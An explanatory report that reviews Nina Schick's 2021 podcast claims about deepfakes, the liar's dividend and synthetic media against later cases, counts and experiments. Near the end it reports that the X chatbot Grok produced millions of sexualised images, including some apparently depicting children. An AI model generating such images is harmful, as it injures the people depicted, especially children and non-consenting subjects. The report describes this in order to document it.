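# Nina Schick on deepfakes and disinformation: her 2021 80,000 Hours interview and the evidence for its claims

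## What Schick argued in 2021, and the technology she described

Deepfakes are pictures or recordings, made with artificial intelligence (AI), of people doing or saying things they never did or said. The word dates from the end of 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Journalists and legal scholars soon warned that such videos could swing elections or start wars. Nina Schick, a political commentator and consultant, joined that debate with a book in 2020 and a series of talks and interviews.

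On 6 April 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released a two-hour interview with Schick, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was head of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing global problems. Schick said she worried less that people would believe fakes than that they would stop believing real recordings, which would let the powerful deny what they had done.

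Schick came to the subject from geopolitics. In 2014 she worked at a Westminster think tank on the European response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. In *Deepfakes*, Schick (2020) recalls an argument from that year with a Kremlin-friendly commentator who denied that Russia was at war. They could not agree on basic facts, and she concluded that without a shared reality they had no basis for a conversation. In 2018 she helped an AI company clone Donald Trump's voice as a demonstration for a group of leaders she was advising, including Joe Biden. Her book went on sale in Britain in August 2020 as *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*. The technologist Aviv Ovadya coined "infocalypse" in 2016; Schick uses it to mean the increasingly dangerous and untrustworthy information environment in which most people now live.

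### Terms

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI, for any purpose. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real or invented person doing or saying something they never did or said. A cheapfake is media that misleads without AI, through ordinary editing or by presenting real footage in a false context. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive, and misinformation is false information spread without that intent.

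Schick used "deepfake" inconsistently. In an interview with the marketing writer Mark Schaefer, published in *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), she reserved the word for the misuse of synthetic media. In her conversation with Wiblin, released about six weeks later, she used it for synthetic media in general. The difference matters for her forecasts, because a prediction about synthetic media covers staff training videos as well as forgeries.

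A false denial is the claim that an authentic recording or report is fake. The liar's dividend, a phrase Schick borrowed from two academics, is what a person gains from a false denial because the public knows fakes exist. Her remedies involve detectors and provenance. Detectors are software that estimates whether a piece of media is synthetic. Provenance is a verifiable record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was edited.

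### How deepfakes were made

Schick dates the breakthrough to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, then a graduate student, published a way to make neural networks produce new content. Networks of the time were good at sorting pictures into categories and poor at creating them. Goodfellow and his colleagues set two networks against each other in what they called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Training runs as follows:

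1. The generator takes a string of random numbers, z, and turns it into an image, G(z). At first the image is noise.
2. The discriminator receives an image x, sometimes a real photograph and sometimes the generator's work, and returns a probability D(x) that it is real.
3. The discriminator adjusts its internal weights so that it scores real photographs higher and generated ones lower.
4. The generator adjusts its own weights in whatever direction raises the discriminator's score for its images. It never sees the real photographs and learns only from the discriminator's reaction.
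5. The two repeat this many thousands of times.

The discriminator is trained to maximize, and the generator to minimize, V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where E is an average over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator scores an image at p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the image's probability among real photographs and q(x) its probability among generated ones. If the generator comes to match the real photographs exactly, this score is one half for every image, and the discriminator can only guess.

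*Facing reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, gives an example of how flaws in deepfakes disappear. People in early deepfake videos did not blink, because the training photographs rarely showed anyone with closed eyes. Developers fixed this by adding footage of blinking, which also removed an easy way of spotting fakes.

Schick wrongly traces the Reddit videos of 2017 to Goodfellow's GANs. Those face swaps were made with autoencoders, an older kind of network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. To swap faces, a programmer trains one shared encoder on photographs of two people, A and B, and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder learns what the two sets of photographs have in common, such as expression, head angle and lighting. Each decoder learns to reconstruct one person's face from the code. The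 programmer then encodes a frame of B and decodes it with A's decoder, which produces A's face with B's expression, and the software pastes the result back into the frame. This method doesn't need a discriminator, although some later tools added one. GANs did produce the invented faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, her other example.

Face-swapping took a lot of work. The creator of a well-known series of Tom Cruise deepfakes, quoted in Reaction's *Seeing is no longer believing*, spent weeks on each clip, using the open-source program DeepFaceLab and ordinary editing tools. Schick likewise told Wiblin in 2021 that sophisticated video deepfakes were much harder to make than "hysterical" reporting suggested, and that political liars did not need them while cheapfakes worked so well.

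Diffusion models have since replaced both methods as the leading approach. Engineers add random noise to real images or clips in small steps and train a network to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description or a reference picture. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo generate video this way. Users now type a sentence or upload a photograph instead of training a model for each face. Schick was therefore right about the fall in cost, though it came mostly from a technique she did not mention.

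### Two forecasts for 2030

Schick predicted that by the end of the decade a YouTuber or TikToker would be able to produce what only a Hollywood studio could produce in 2021. In her book she had made the bolder prediction that Hollywood-level special effects would be available on any smartphone within a few years. Her favourite evidence was a lone YouTuber's reworking of the digital de-ageing in Martin Scorsese's *The Irishman*. In *We need to talk about data*, an undated article evidently from 2020, she wrote that the YouTuber had spent a week with free software and arguably improved on the film's multimillion-dollar effects. The London video company Synthesia was more cautious, estimating in *The future of synthetic media* that a Hollywood-grade film made in a web browser was 10 to 15 years away.

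For single effects and short clips, the forecast came true about five years early. Lyu (2026), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who specialises in deepfakes, wrote that AI-made faces, voices and whole-body performances improved during 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected. He judged that they now reliably fool untrained people in low-resolution video calls and on social media. This is an expert's assessment, not a measurement, but it covers the settings in which most people see video. *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, by Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli (2025), describes the company's adoption of Sora 2. It discusses eight-second clips and says that AI video has become "good enough" for most business uses but is not yet "great". A feature film also needs characters, sets and a story that stay consistent for two hours, and neither man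 gives evidence that AI can produce that.

The second forecast was that up to 90% of audiovisual content online would be synthetic by the end of the decade. Schick attributed it to "some experts" and twice called it a "punchy stat", but insisted that the direction was clear. In her 2020 article, she had written that experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, though she allowed that this might be ambitious. Europol then extended the claim from video to all online content, writing that experts expected as much as 90% of it to be synthetic by 2026. Its only source was Schick's book, cited without a page number. Europol may have taken 2026 from the middle of her five-to-seven-year range. The journalist Maggie Harrison, in *Experts*, reported the Europol estimate under a headline that changed "may be" to "will be". The speaker agency Riva Media, in *Nina Schick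 author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, credited Schick herself with predicting that over 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2030.

The expert was probably Riparbelli, who recalls predicting around 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick mentioned the 90% figure to Wiblin right after praising Synthesia, whose product would benefit from such a future. No document confirms that he was the expert, and his percentage and scope differ from hers.

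Schick has professional ties to two companies she praised in the interview, but it is unclear whether they began before or after it. She commended Synthesia to Wiblin for its corporate videos and named Truepic, which authenticates photographs as the camera takes them, among the "brilliant" partners in a provenance coalition. She mentioned no tie to either. A 2023 speaker biography for the Fraud Conference describes her as an adviser to both, and *AI Advisory*, a page on her website in July 2024, carried endorsements from each. By April 2026 her *Advisory Portfolio* listed both firms and mentioned "active advisory and equity positions", without specifying where she held equity. Whenever the ties began, the 90% figure warrants the same caution as any industry forecast.

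Nobody has measured the synthetic share of online video, and Riparbelli concedes that it is hard to measure. The existing counts cover text. Graphite, a marketing firm, has published two studies, whose titles, as listed by UTS (2026), conflict on whether AI writes more online articles than humans or about as many. According to Lenz, an automated fact-checking site, one of them sampled over 65,000 articles and classed more than half as AI-generated, mostly news updates, how-to guides and product descriptions. Such results depend heavily on how "AI-generated" is defined. The Decoder's *Misleading claims that most web content is now AI-generated are spreading* criticised a study that counted a text as AI-generated once a detector flagged 51% of its words.

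The same difficulty would be worse for video. Schick told Schaefer that content would be "wholly or partially" generated by AI. If a beauty filter or an automatic caption counts as partial generation, the share may already be close to 90%. The forecast is far bolder if only wholly generated footage counts and the share is measured by hours watched instead of files uploaded. Schick never said which she meant, so anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will first have to choose a definition for her.

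### From cheap fakes to doubt

Her political argument does not need the 90%. It needs only that convincing fakes become common enough for everyone to know about them. Spread across the interview, it has five premises:

1. People treat video as an extension of their own perception, and they have assumed that convincing forgery takes a Hollywood budget.
2. AI puts such forgery within anyone's reach.
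3. Whoever knows this can doubt any recording, including an authentic one.
4. Doubt serves best those who have lawyers, a public platform and loyal followers.
5. A democracy whose citizens share no facts has nowhere to begin a debate.

Wiblin asked Schick which she feared more, a public that believes every fake or a public that believes nothing. She chose the second. She thought people become less gullible with experience, and that younger people who grew up with filters and computer-generated influencers already sense when an image is artificial. She made an exception for the billions of people then coming online for the first time. She considered cynicism harder to reduce, because the more teachers and journalists warn about deepfakes, the more reason people have to dismiss real footage. Schick called this a catch-22 but still wanted the warnings.

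The argument depends most on the third premise, which had the least support. People who can doubt a recording will not necessarily do so. Schick cited Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican congressional candidate who published a 23-page report calling the video of George Floyd's killing a deepfake, but she admitted that Heartstrong had little influence. She also said that strangers sent her videos they disliked and insisted they were fake, though most were real. Wiblin raised an example that points the other way, and Schick took it up. Everybody knows that anyone can paste an invented quotation beside a photograph of Einstein, yet people still believe the quotations. Knowing that something can be forged is evidently not enough to make people doubt it. The two observations are consistent if people doubt selectively, accepting what suits them and calling the rest fake. This claim is narrower and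 more plausible than a general loss of belief in recordings.

Wiblin pushed back on the fourth premise. He argued that if anyone can disown a recording, people also gain protection when they are caught doing something harmless that their society punishes. Schick had just described a Malaysian minister who dismissed a gay sex video as a deepfake, and Wiblin thought the denial might have been a good thing. Schick answered that the minister's partner, who lacked his power, went to prison, and that an official filmed taking a bribe or ordering a massacre could use the same excuse. Schick's argument is the stronger one on inequality. It is less clear that doubt always benefits the powerful, since in Gabon, another of her cases, the president's opponents made the deepfake claim.

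Schick expected doubt about what is real to strengthen authoritarian states, because a government that controls its country's media can declare footage of abuses in Xinjiang a deepfake without effective challenge. In an open society, she argued, rival versions multiply until nobody accepts any of them. As evidence, she said that China had outlawed deepfakes outright. This was an overstatement, since the Chinese rules in force from January 2020 required labels on synthetic media and prohibited its use for fake news. Wiblin asked whether a flood of fabricated evidence might undermine official narratives as well. Schick pointed to how quickly Beijing had censored early reports of COVID-19, though she added that the doctor whom the authorities silenced became a national hero. She did not think democratic collapse was likely everywhere, and said that if any Western country could overcome its polarisation,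 it was the United States.

Her largest claim was that the problem is as important as climate change, because everything exists within the information ecosystem. Wiblin and Harris reported this but wrote that 80,000 Hours had not done enough research to weigh in. The reasoning is thin. From the fact that a system touches everything, we can infer how widely damage could spread, but not how much damage there is, and one could say the same of electricity or schooling. Climate scientists can at least compare temperatures across decades, but when Wiblin asked whether people were more misinformed than they had been 10 or 200 years earlier, Schick agreed that nobody knew how to measure it.

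### Societies without recordings

Wiblin's most probing objection was that societies functioned before about 1900, when hardly anyone could prove an event with a recording. People relied on newspapers and witnesses whose honesty they had some reason to trust. He suggested that the twentieth century was perhaps an unusual period in which people could record sound and moving images but could not yet fabricate them, and that deepfakes merely end it.

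Schick replied that this would mean a return to the "pre-Enlightenment age" and compared it to the Dark Ages. The comparison is wrong as history, because the Enlightenment and the growth of parliaments, modern science and the jury trial all took place without recordings. Her second point, which she called "censorship through noise", is stronger. A reader in 1900 could learn which of a handful of sources to trust, but a reader now faces an endless supply and may fall back on instinct. Wiblin granted that people in 1800 must often have taken advantage of the fact that no one could prove what they had said or done.

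Schick also weakened her first premise in this exchange. She described a famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln in which an artist had put Lincoln's head on the body of the pro-slavery politician John C. Calhoun. She said the forgery went unnoticed for a century. If manipulation is as old as photography, recordings were never the irrefutable evidence she said people had taken them to be. She replied that AI differs in accessibility, scale and fidelity, and that it extends forgery to voices and moving pictures.

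The philosopher Regina Rini had published a stronger version of the worry in 2020. She argued that recordings matter chiefly because they keep testimony honest. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie, as when a politician is caught on tape. More often, the possibility of being recorded makes people careful about what they assert. Rini expects deepfakes to remove both checks, and calls the result a backstop crisis. Her argument gives Schick a better answer to Wiblin than the one she gave him. The trust people now place in one another's word developed alongside cameras, so if people stopped trusting recordings, whatever habits kept witnesses honest in 1900 would not automatically return.

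Other philosophers think the alarm is overdone. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, a survey chapter, includes Joshua Habgood-Coote and Keith Raymond Harris among them. Habgood-Coote criticizes what he calls the "epistemic apocalypse" narrative, in which deepfakes destroy knowledge and only better technology can save it. He argues that recordings have always owed their authority to social norms, such as a newspaper's rules on retouching, and that photography went through earlier waves of manipulation without any such collapse. Harris argues that much of a video's credibility depends on its source, so viewers rightly distrust a realistic clip from a dubious account and accept a poor one from a reporter they trust. Wiblin had made nearly the same point about good sourcing.

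The two sides agree more than their different terms suggest. Habgood-Coote and Harris rely on institutions that can vouch for a recording, and Schick's complaint is that people are abandoning such institutions for what she called their "influencer of choice". If she is right, deepfakes worsen a loss of trust that began elsewhere. She herself described them as only the latest threat to an ecosystem already in decay. If people are not abandoning these institutions, cheap forgeries should do much less harm than she feared, even if they become very convincing.

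### Schick's work since 2021

In the interview Schick already described her current research as "the synthetic future" and said she had come to it through disinformation. Her public profile has since shifted further from disinformation towards AI. The 2023 Fraud Conference biography describes her as a specialist in generative AI and the founder of Tamang Ventures, an advisory firm. *Nina Schick*, a profile from the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, also lists a Substack newsletter called "The Era of Generative AI". By 2026 her website described her as a strategic partner to firms building "the infrastructure of intelligence". The concern of her book still appears on the site mainly in the entry for Truepic, whose chief executive, Jeff McGregor, writes that she shares the company's vision of "a more authentic internet".

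## Recorded cases and counts: false denials, elections and sexual abuse

In 2021, Schick gave examples of false denials but no count of them. In *Deepfakes Q&A with Nina Schick part 2*, an interview for the British AI company Faculty, she called the liar's dividend the biggest effect of deepfakes so far and cited the president of Gabon as an example. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she cited Gabon again, along with a Malaysian minister and the killing of George Floyd. All three recordings were almost certainly real, but she got important details of the stories wrong.

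### Gabon

Ali Bongo, then Gabon's president, had a stroke in October 2018 and stopped appearing in public. The government released a few photographs and a silent video, and admitted to the stroke only on 9 December. On New Year's Eve Bongo gave his usual televised address. He looked rigid and blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Too little blinking was a known flaw of early deepfakes. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, called the video of the address a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers attempted a coup.

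Schick told Wiblin that the plotters acted because they thought the video was a deepfake and Bongo was dead. They did cite the video, but they evidently took it as real footage of a sick man. According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), their leader said on state radio that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's "ability to carry out the responsibilities of his office". *Gabon*, by the digital rights group Internet Without Borders, quotes another line from their statement, which condemned those displaying "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". Schick also said that the coup did not escalate into violence, but the presidency reported that two of the soldiers died.

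For Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the forensics researcher Hany Farid compared the address with older footage of Bongo and thought something looked wrong. Deeptrace, a company that built deepfake detectors, believed the video was not a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported that later forensic analysis found no alteration, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist who accused the government of hiding the illness, had thought all along that the man was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes.

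MIT Technology Review nevertheless overstated the effect of deepfakes when it concluded that the mere idea of them had sped up the country's unravelling. Gabonese people had good reason to distrust their government whether or not they had heard of deepfakes. Under the constitution, a finding that Bongo was unfit would have put the president of the Senate in charge and triggered an election within 60 days, so the ruling party had a motive to hide his condition. The government later withdrew a French radio correspondent's accreditation over a report on Bongo's health. Some citizens certainly used the word "deepfake" for their suspicions, but nobody has shown that this influenced the soldiers.

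### Malaysia

No court sentenced the man who admitted to being in the Malaysian video, although Schick told Wiblin that he went to prison. He did lose a great deal.

The videos reached journalists through WhatsApp on 11 June 2019. They showed two men having sex, which is a crime in Malaysia. The next day Haziq Abdullah Abdul Aziz, a deputy minister's private secretary, confessed to being one of the men and named the economic affairs minister, Azmin Ali, as the other. Azmin denied it and alleged a plot to destroy his career. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad supported him. In The Star's *Videos are all 'cooked up', says Dr M* (2019), Mahathir blamed people with political agendas and told reporters, "One day you may see my picture also like that."

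The technical evidence went against the claim of forgery. Free Malaysia Today's *Digital forensics experts not convinced that gay sex videos are fake* (2019) reported that at least two experts doubted that anyone had doctored the clips with AI. Azmin's office rejected such findings and filed a police report, according to Malay Mail's *Azmin’s office refute expert analyses, maintain viral sex videos are fake* (2019). Malaysia's cybersecurity agency and forensic experts in the United States then examined the footage. Malaysiakini's *Sex videos* (2020) reports that in January 2020 the attorney-general, Tommy Thomas, announced that the videos were authentic but their resolution was too poor to identify either man, so he would not prosecute anyone. His statement did not mention Haziq's confession.

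Azmin had therefore claimed both that the footage was fake and that he was not in it. The investigation resolved only the first claim, which was a false denial regardless of who was in the footage. Whether Azmin was in it remains unproven, and Schick did not address that.

The two men still fared very differently. Police arrested Haziq at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June, and in July they held him for nine days before releasing him on bail, The Borneo Post (2019) reported. The ministry sacked him over what it called a "sordid" admission, according to The Star's *Haziq sacked from Ministry over ‘sordid’ confession* (2019). His party, of which Azmin was deputy president, expelled him. The official ground was that he had accused a party leader of corruption without evidence, according to The Star's *Haziq expelled from PKR for accusing party leader of corruption without evidence* (2019). Azmin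 was still a minister when the case closed, and he told Reuters that the decision vindicated him, in a report The Fiji Times ran as *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot*.

Schick was right that the less powerful man faced consequences and the minister didn't. But only the less powerful man had confessed, which would have led to different outcomes even before deepfakes. Both men avoided court because the footage was blurred, not because deepfakes exist. In *Political Deepfakes and the Fragility of Authority in Malaysia*, Khoo (2026) writes that the experts' assessments did little to settle the political argument.

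### The Floyd video

Winnie Heartstrong claimed in a YouTube video of 3 June 2020 that George Floyd was alive (Duke 2020, *Fact Check*). By 15 June she was claiming that he had died in 2016 (Thalen, *Republican candidate calls George Floyd’s death a deepfake ‘hoax’*). Schick described Heartstrong's 23-page document to Wiblin as an academic report, but Heartstrong said she wrote it with the help of "citizen investigators" (The Hill, *GOP House candidate publishes 23-page report claiming George Floyd death was deepfake*). The document claimed that everybody in the footage of Floyd's death was a digital composite of at least two real people. Two autopsies and recordings from several angles refute her claims.

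Few people seem to have believed her. She celebrated the spread of her video among Spanish followers of QAnon, the conspiracy movement, and Change.org took down her petition for an investigation. In August she lost the Republican primary with 4,367 votes, or 38.5%, according to the Missouri Secretary of State (2020). Those votes are weak evidence of how many people believed the theory, since many of her voters may never have heard of it.

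She was also adding to a rumour that was already circulating. PolitiFact's *Conspiracy theory falsely claims George Floyd’s death was staged* traces such claims to pro-Trump Facebook groups on 27 May, two days after the killing. These claims alleged a plot involving actors, not AI. One 22-minute video claiming that Floyd was alive had a potential audience of nearly 1.3 million, according to LSU's *Fake news, disinformation and the George Floyd protests*, though Facebook users shared it fewer than 100 times.

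Schick thought that a claim like Heartstrong's might find believers by 2024, 2028 or 2030. Two weeks after the podcast came out, a jury that had watched the bystander's video convicted the police officer, Derek Chauvin, of murdering Floyd. The falsehood that has lasted so far is a different one, that Floyd died of a drug overdose, as PolitiFact (2025) found on the fifth anniversary of his death. Someone who believes this can accept that the video is real and still reject what it shows, so proof of its authenticity won't change their mind.

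None of this shows how often false denials succeed. When one succeeds completely, the public believes the recording is fake, so nobody adds it to the list. Reporters also don't write about an obscure person's denial that fails immediately. The famous cases fall between these extremes. Only experiments, in which researchers decide who denies what, can measure the effect of a denial.

### Doubts about other leaders

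Rumours about a leader's health have led people to question real footage in richer countries too. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* reports that social media users took a visual glitch in a video of Donald Trump as a sign of AI. He had recently looked unwell at a 9/11 commemoration. Grok, the chatbot built into X, at first said the video could be fake. It then reversed itself, citing Farid, whose analysis attributed the glitch to morph cuts, an editing effect that smooths the join between two clips.

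People similarly doubted real footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during the 2026 war with Iran. The University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video* describes how fact-checkers at Boom used a detector from Lyu's laboratory to expose an AI-generated clip that purported to show his death. Someone who wanted to believe he was dead could accept the forged clip and reject the real ones, which is the selective doubt that Schick's examples suggested.

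Bongo, Trump and Netanyahu gained nothing from this, because they were trying to get real recordings believed. Schick still used the phrase "liar's dividend" for Gabon too.

### Deniability and privacy

Wiblin suggested that deniability can protect people whose conduct is harmless, including from blackmail, because they could disown secret recordings. He accepted the drawback that criminals can disown recordings too. Richard Nixon, by contrast, could not plausibly have claimed that his tapes were synthetic.

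The Malaysian case supports his argument more than he realised. Anwar Ibrahim, the party leader who announced Haziq's expulsion, had spent about a decade in jail under the country's sodomy law, on charges he called politically motivated. Where a state uses such a law against its opponents, a believable denial protects people who have done nothing wrong. Khoo recounts that in September 2025 blackmailers threatened Malaysian legislators with AI-made sexual videos unless they paid US$100,000. If the public assumes such videos are fake, the threat loses some of its force.

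Schick replied that whether people can make use of a denial depends on their power. Someone blackmailed by a stranger for $1,000 over a fake porn video has no lawyers or public platform to get a denial heard. She cited Witness, which helps civilians document human rights abuses. Its programme director, Sam Gregory, told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared their footage of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation. Private citizens also rarely have the option of asking an expert to analyse a video. Farid told Mother Jones that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had asked him to do so, often for videos that purported to show them in sexual situations.

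Schick's argument is stronger than Wiblin's when the recording shows an abuse of power, because the public then loses evidence it needs. Her argument is weaker for purely private conduct, where the benefit Wiblin described is real, if unevenly shared. Powerful people also don't always need a denial. In her other example, the *Access Hollywood* tape, Trump boasted of grabbing women. By her own account, he apologised in 2016, his supporters forgave him, and he began calling the tape fake only afterwards.

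### Elections and influence campaigns

The tools had been available for a couple of years by 2021, and Wiblin wondered why the predicted chaos had not happened. As late as October 2019, Deeptrace had found no known use of a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. Schick attributed the absence of chaos to the effectiveness of cheapfakes and the difficulty of forging video well. Her example of an effective cheapfake was a composite picture of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan boy's throat, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had pinned to his Twitter page. She said it looked like a child's work in Photoshop but still caused a diplomatic row.

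Forgery has since become easy, so her two reasons can be tested against each other. If difficulty had been deterring political liars, deceptive deepfakes should have multiplied once the tools improved, whereas better tools should have changed much less if cheapfakes were already good enough.

The elections of 2024 favour the second explanation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, working from a worldwide list compiled by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and an American candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out what he typed. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar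 content would have cost to make without AI and found that it would have been cheap.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 16 viral AI-made fakes during the British general election of 2024 and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Both counts include only fakes that somebody noticed in public, so they leave out clips shared only in private WhatsApp groups and forgeries so good that nobody suspects them. The totals are therefore minimums, though as many fakes as the early predictions suggested would be hard to miss.

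Inventories are even less useful for measuring effects on votes. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. Biden won it comfortably, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call, which would require knowing who listened, who believed it and who would otherwise have voted. The Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the American presidential result that November, but said the data on voters' behaviour were too poor to rule out an effect.

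Cheap video has not made older methods obsolete in the two years since. In October 2026 OpenAI described Russian and Iranian campaigns whose accounts it had banned, the news site The Record reported that month. The Russian group set up a bogus research centre in Latin America, apparently without the local staff knowing who was behind it, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that it passed off as leaks. Officials had to deny some of the resulting stories. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed close to 100 articles, counting reprints, in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media attracted little notice. AI helped with the writing, but the campaigns relied on front organisations, false names and editors who did not check. OpenAI can report only what it sees on its own service, so these cases are not evidence about groups that make video with other firms'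 tools. They do fit the view Schick expressed in 2021 that political liars can manage without deepfakes.

### Sexual deepfakes

Wiblin's question about missing scandals concerned politics, but most deepfakes were not political. The Deeptrace report that found no disinformation campaigns in 2019 also counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without the subject's consent. Schick told Wiblin that women who worked on the problem were frustrated by how much of the discussion was about politics and commercial uses, though she saw all these uses as part of one spectrum.

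The case they discussed at most length, that of Rana Ayyub, combines the two. Ayyub is an Indian investigative journalist and a critic of the governing Hindu nationalist party, the BJP. In April 2018 a pornographic video with her face in it spread across Indian social media, and somebody published her telephone number. Strangers sent her death threats and asked what she charged for sex. When she went to the police, officers snickered as they watched the video and asked whether she was sure it wasn't her. Wiblin overstated the effect when he said that the attack had completely silenced her and driven her out of public life, since she went on to write columns for the *Washington Post*. But in an account for HuffPost later in 2018, she said it had changed her and made her far more cautious about what she posted.

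Wiblin wondered whether such attacks would do less harm once everyone was familiar with deepfakes. Schick called this very optimistic. She cited women whose faces had appeared in Photoshopped pornography years earlier, and who were humiliated even though everyone already knew about Photoshop. This harm falls outside her larger argument, which is about people trusting false recordings or distrusting true ones. Sexual deepfakes do harm even when every viewer knows they are fake, so neither scepticism nor a perfect detector would prevent most of it.

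In 2020 Schick's friend Henry Ajder and his colleagues at Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) investigated a Telegram bot that turned users' photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. They found such images of about 104,000 women in public channels, some of whom appeared to be minors. In a poll of the bot's users, most said they wanted pictures of women they knew, not celebrities.

By the beginning of 2026 Grok, a mainstream product, was making such images far faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images Grok had posted on X that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted sexualised images broadly, including those of people in revealing clothes such as bikinis, and did not establish how many were made from photographs of real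 people who had not consented.

A count of victims is a better measure of harm. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published estimates from surveys in 11 countries. At least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes during the previous year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25. Surveys miss children who don't know about the deepfakes or won't tell an interviewer about them, and many of the women whose pictures went through the Telegram bot probably never learned of it.

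## Experiments on fake video, false denials and warnings

Researchers have tested three claims Schick made in her interview with Wiblin: that video deceives more than text, that false denials benefit the people who make them, and that teaching people about deepfakes makes them doubt real recordings. The experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of a lie or a denial.

### The macadamia study

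In the interview he published with Harris, Wiblin asked Schick whether video was two or three times as compelling as a written lie. She answered by describing an experiment. As she remembered it, people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are related to coconuts if they saw a picture of both next to the sentence.

She was almost certainly thinking of an experiment by Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*. Seventy psychology students in New Zealand judged trivia statements true or false. Half the statements came with a photograph of their subject that gave no clue to the answer. For example, the statement that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, not coconuts, came with a photograph showing only macadamias.

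The researchers measured how far each student leaned towards answering "true" using the formula c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. H is the share of true statements the student called true, F is the share of false statements the student called true, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A negative c means the student leaned towards "true", and zero means no leaning. Photographs lowered c for hard statements, which people get right about half the time, but had no clear effect on c for easy ones.

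Schick therefore got the direction of the effect right, but the experiment is not evidence that video is more convincing than text. It used genuine still photographs, which accompanied text instead of replacing it. In a companion experiment with 54 Canadian students, a few words describing a photograph ("podium", for example) raised belief about as much as the photograph did. Newman and colleagues concluded that any related detail can help people imagine that a claim is true. The effect itself is solid, and *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) replicated it several times.

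### Watching a lie and reading it

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, came closer to providing the number Wiblin wanted. They used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or receive nothing. The 7,609 American participants then answered two kinds of question. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for instance, they rated whether he had really said it and whether they agreed with him.

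Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first study and 0.28 in the second, but raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. An increase of 0.26 would move someone from the middle of the transcript group to about its 60th percentile, and 0.08 to about the 53rd. Reading the transcript instead of nothing changed people's opinions about as much as watching the video instead of reading the transcript.

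These were existing clips, not deepfakes, and everyone in the video group had to watch them. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may catch more attention than text in a real newsfeed. Schick's other reason for focusing on video, that people increasingly watch instead of reading, could therefore still hold. Even if video is only slightly more persuasive per viewer, it can do more damage than text if many more people see it.

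In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested actual deepfakes. With industry partners and a professional actor, they fabricated a scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, and in autumn 2020 they presented it to 5,724 Americans in different formats. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*. The video made opinions of Warren only slightly worse than the other formats did, and it was no more provocative than an ordinary attack ad.

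In a second task, participants sorted real political videos from fake ones. Party loyalty skewed their judgments of the real videos more than their judgments of the fakes. This is experimental evidence of the selective doubt that Schick's examples suggested.

Seeing and hearing a speaker can help people catch a forgery. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports experiments in which 2,215 participants told real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with audio and video than with a transcript alone. Readers of a transcript can judge only whether the words are plausible, while viewers can also judge the voice and face, which the forger may get wrong. That advantage should shrink as forgeries improve, and Lyu's assessment that they now fool untrained people suggests much of it may already be gone.

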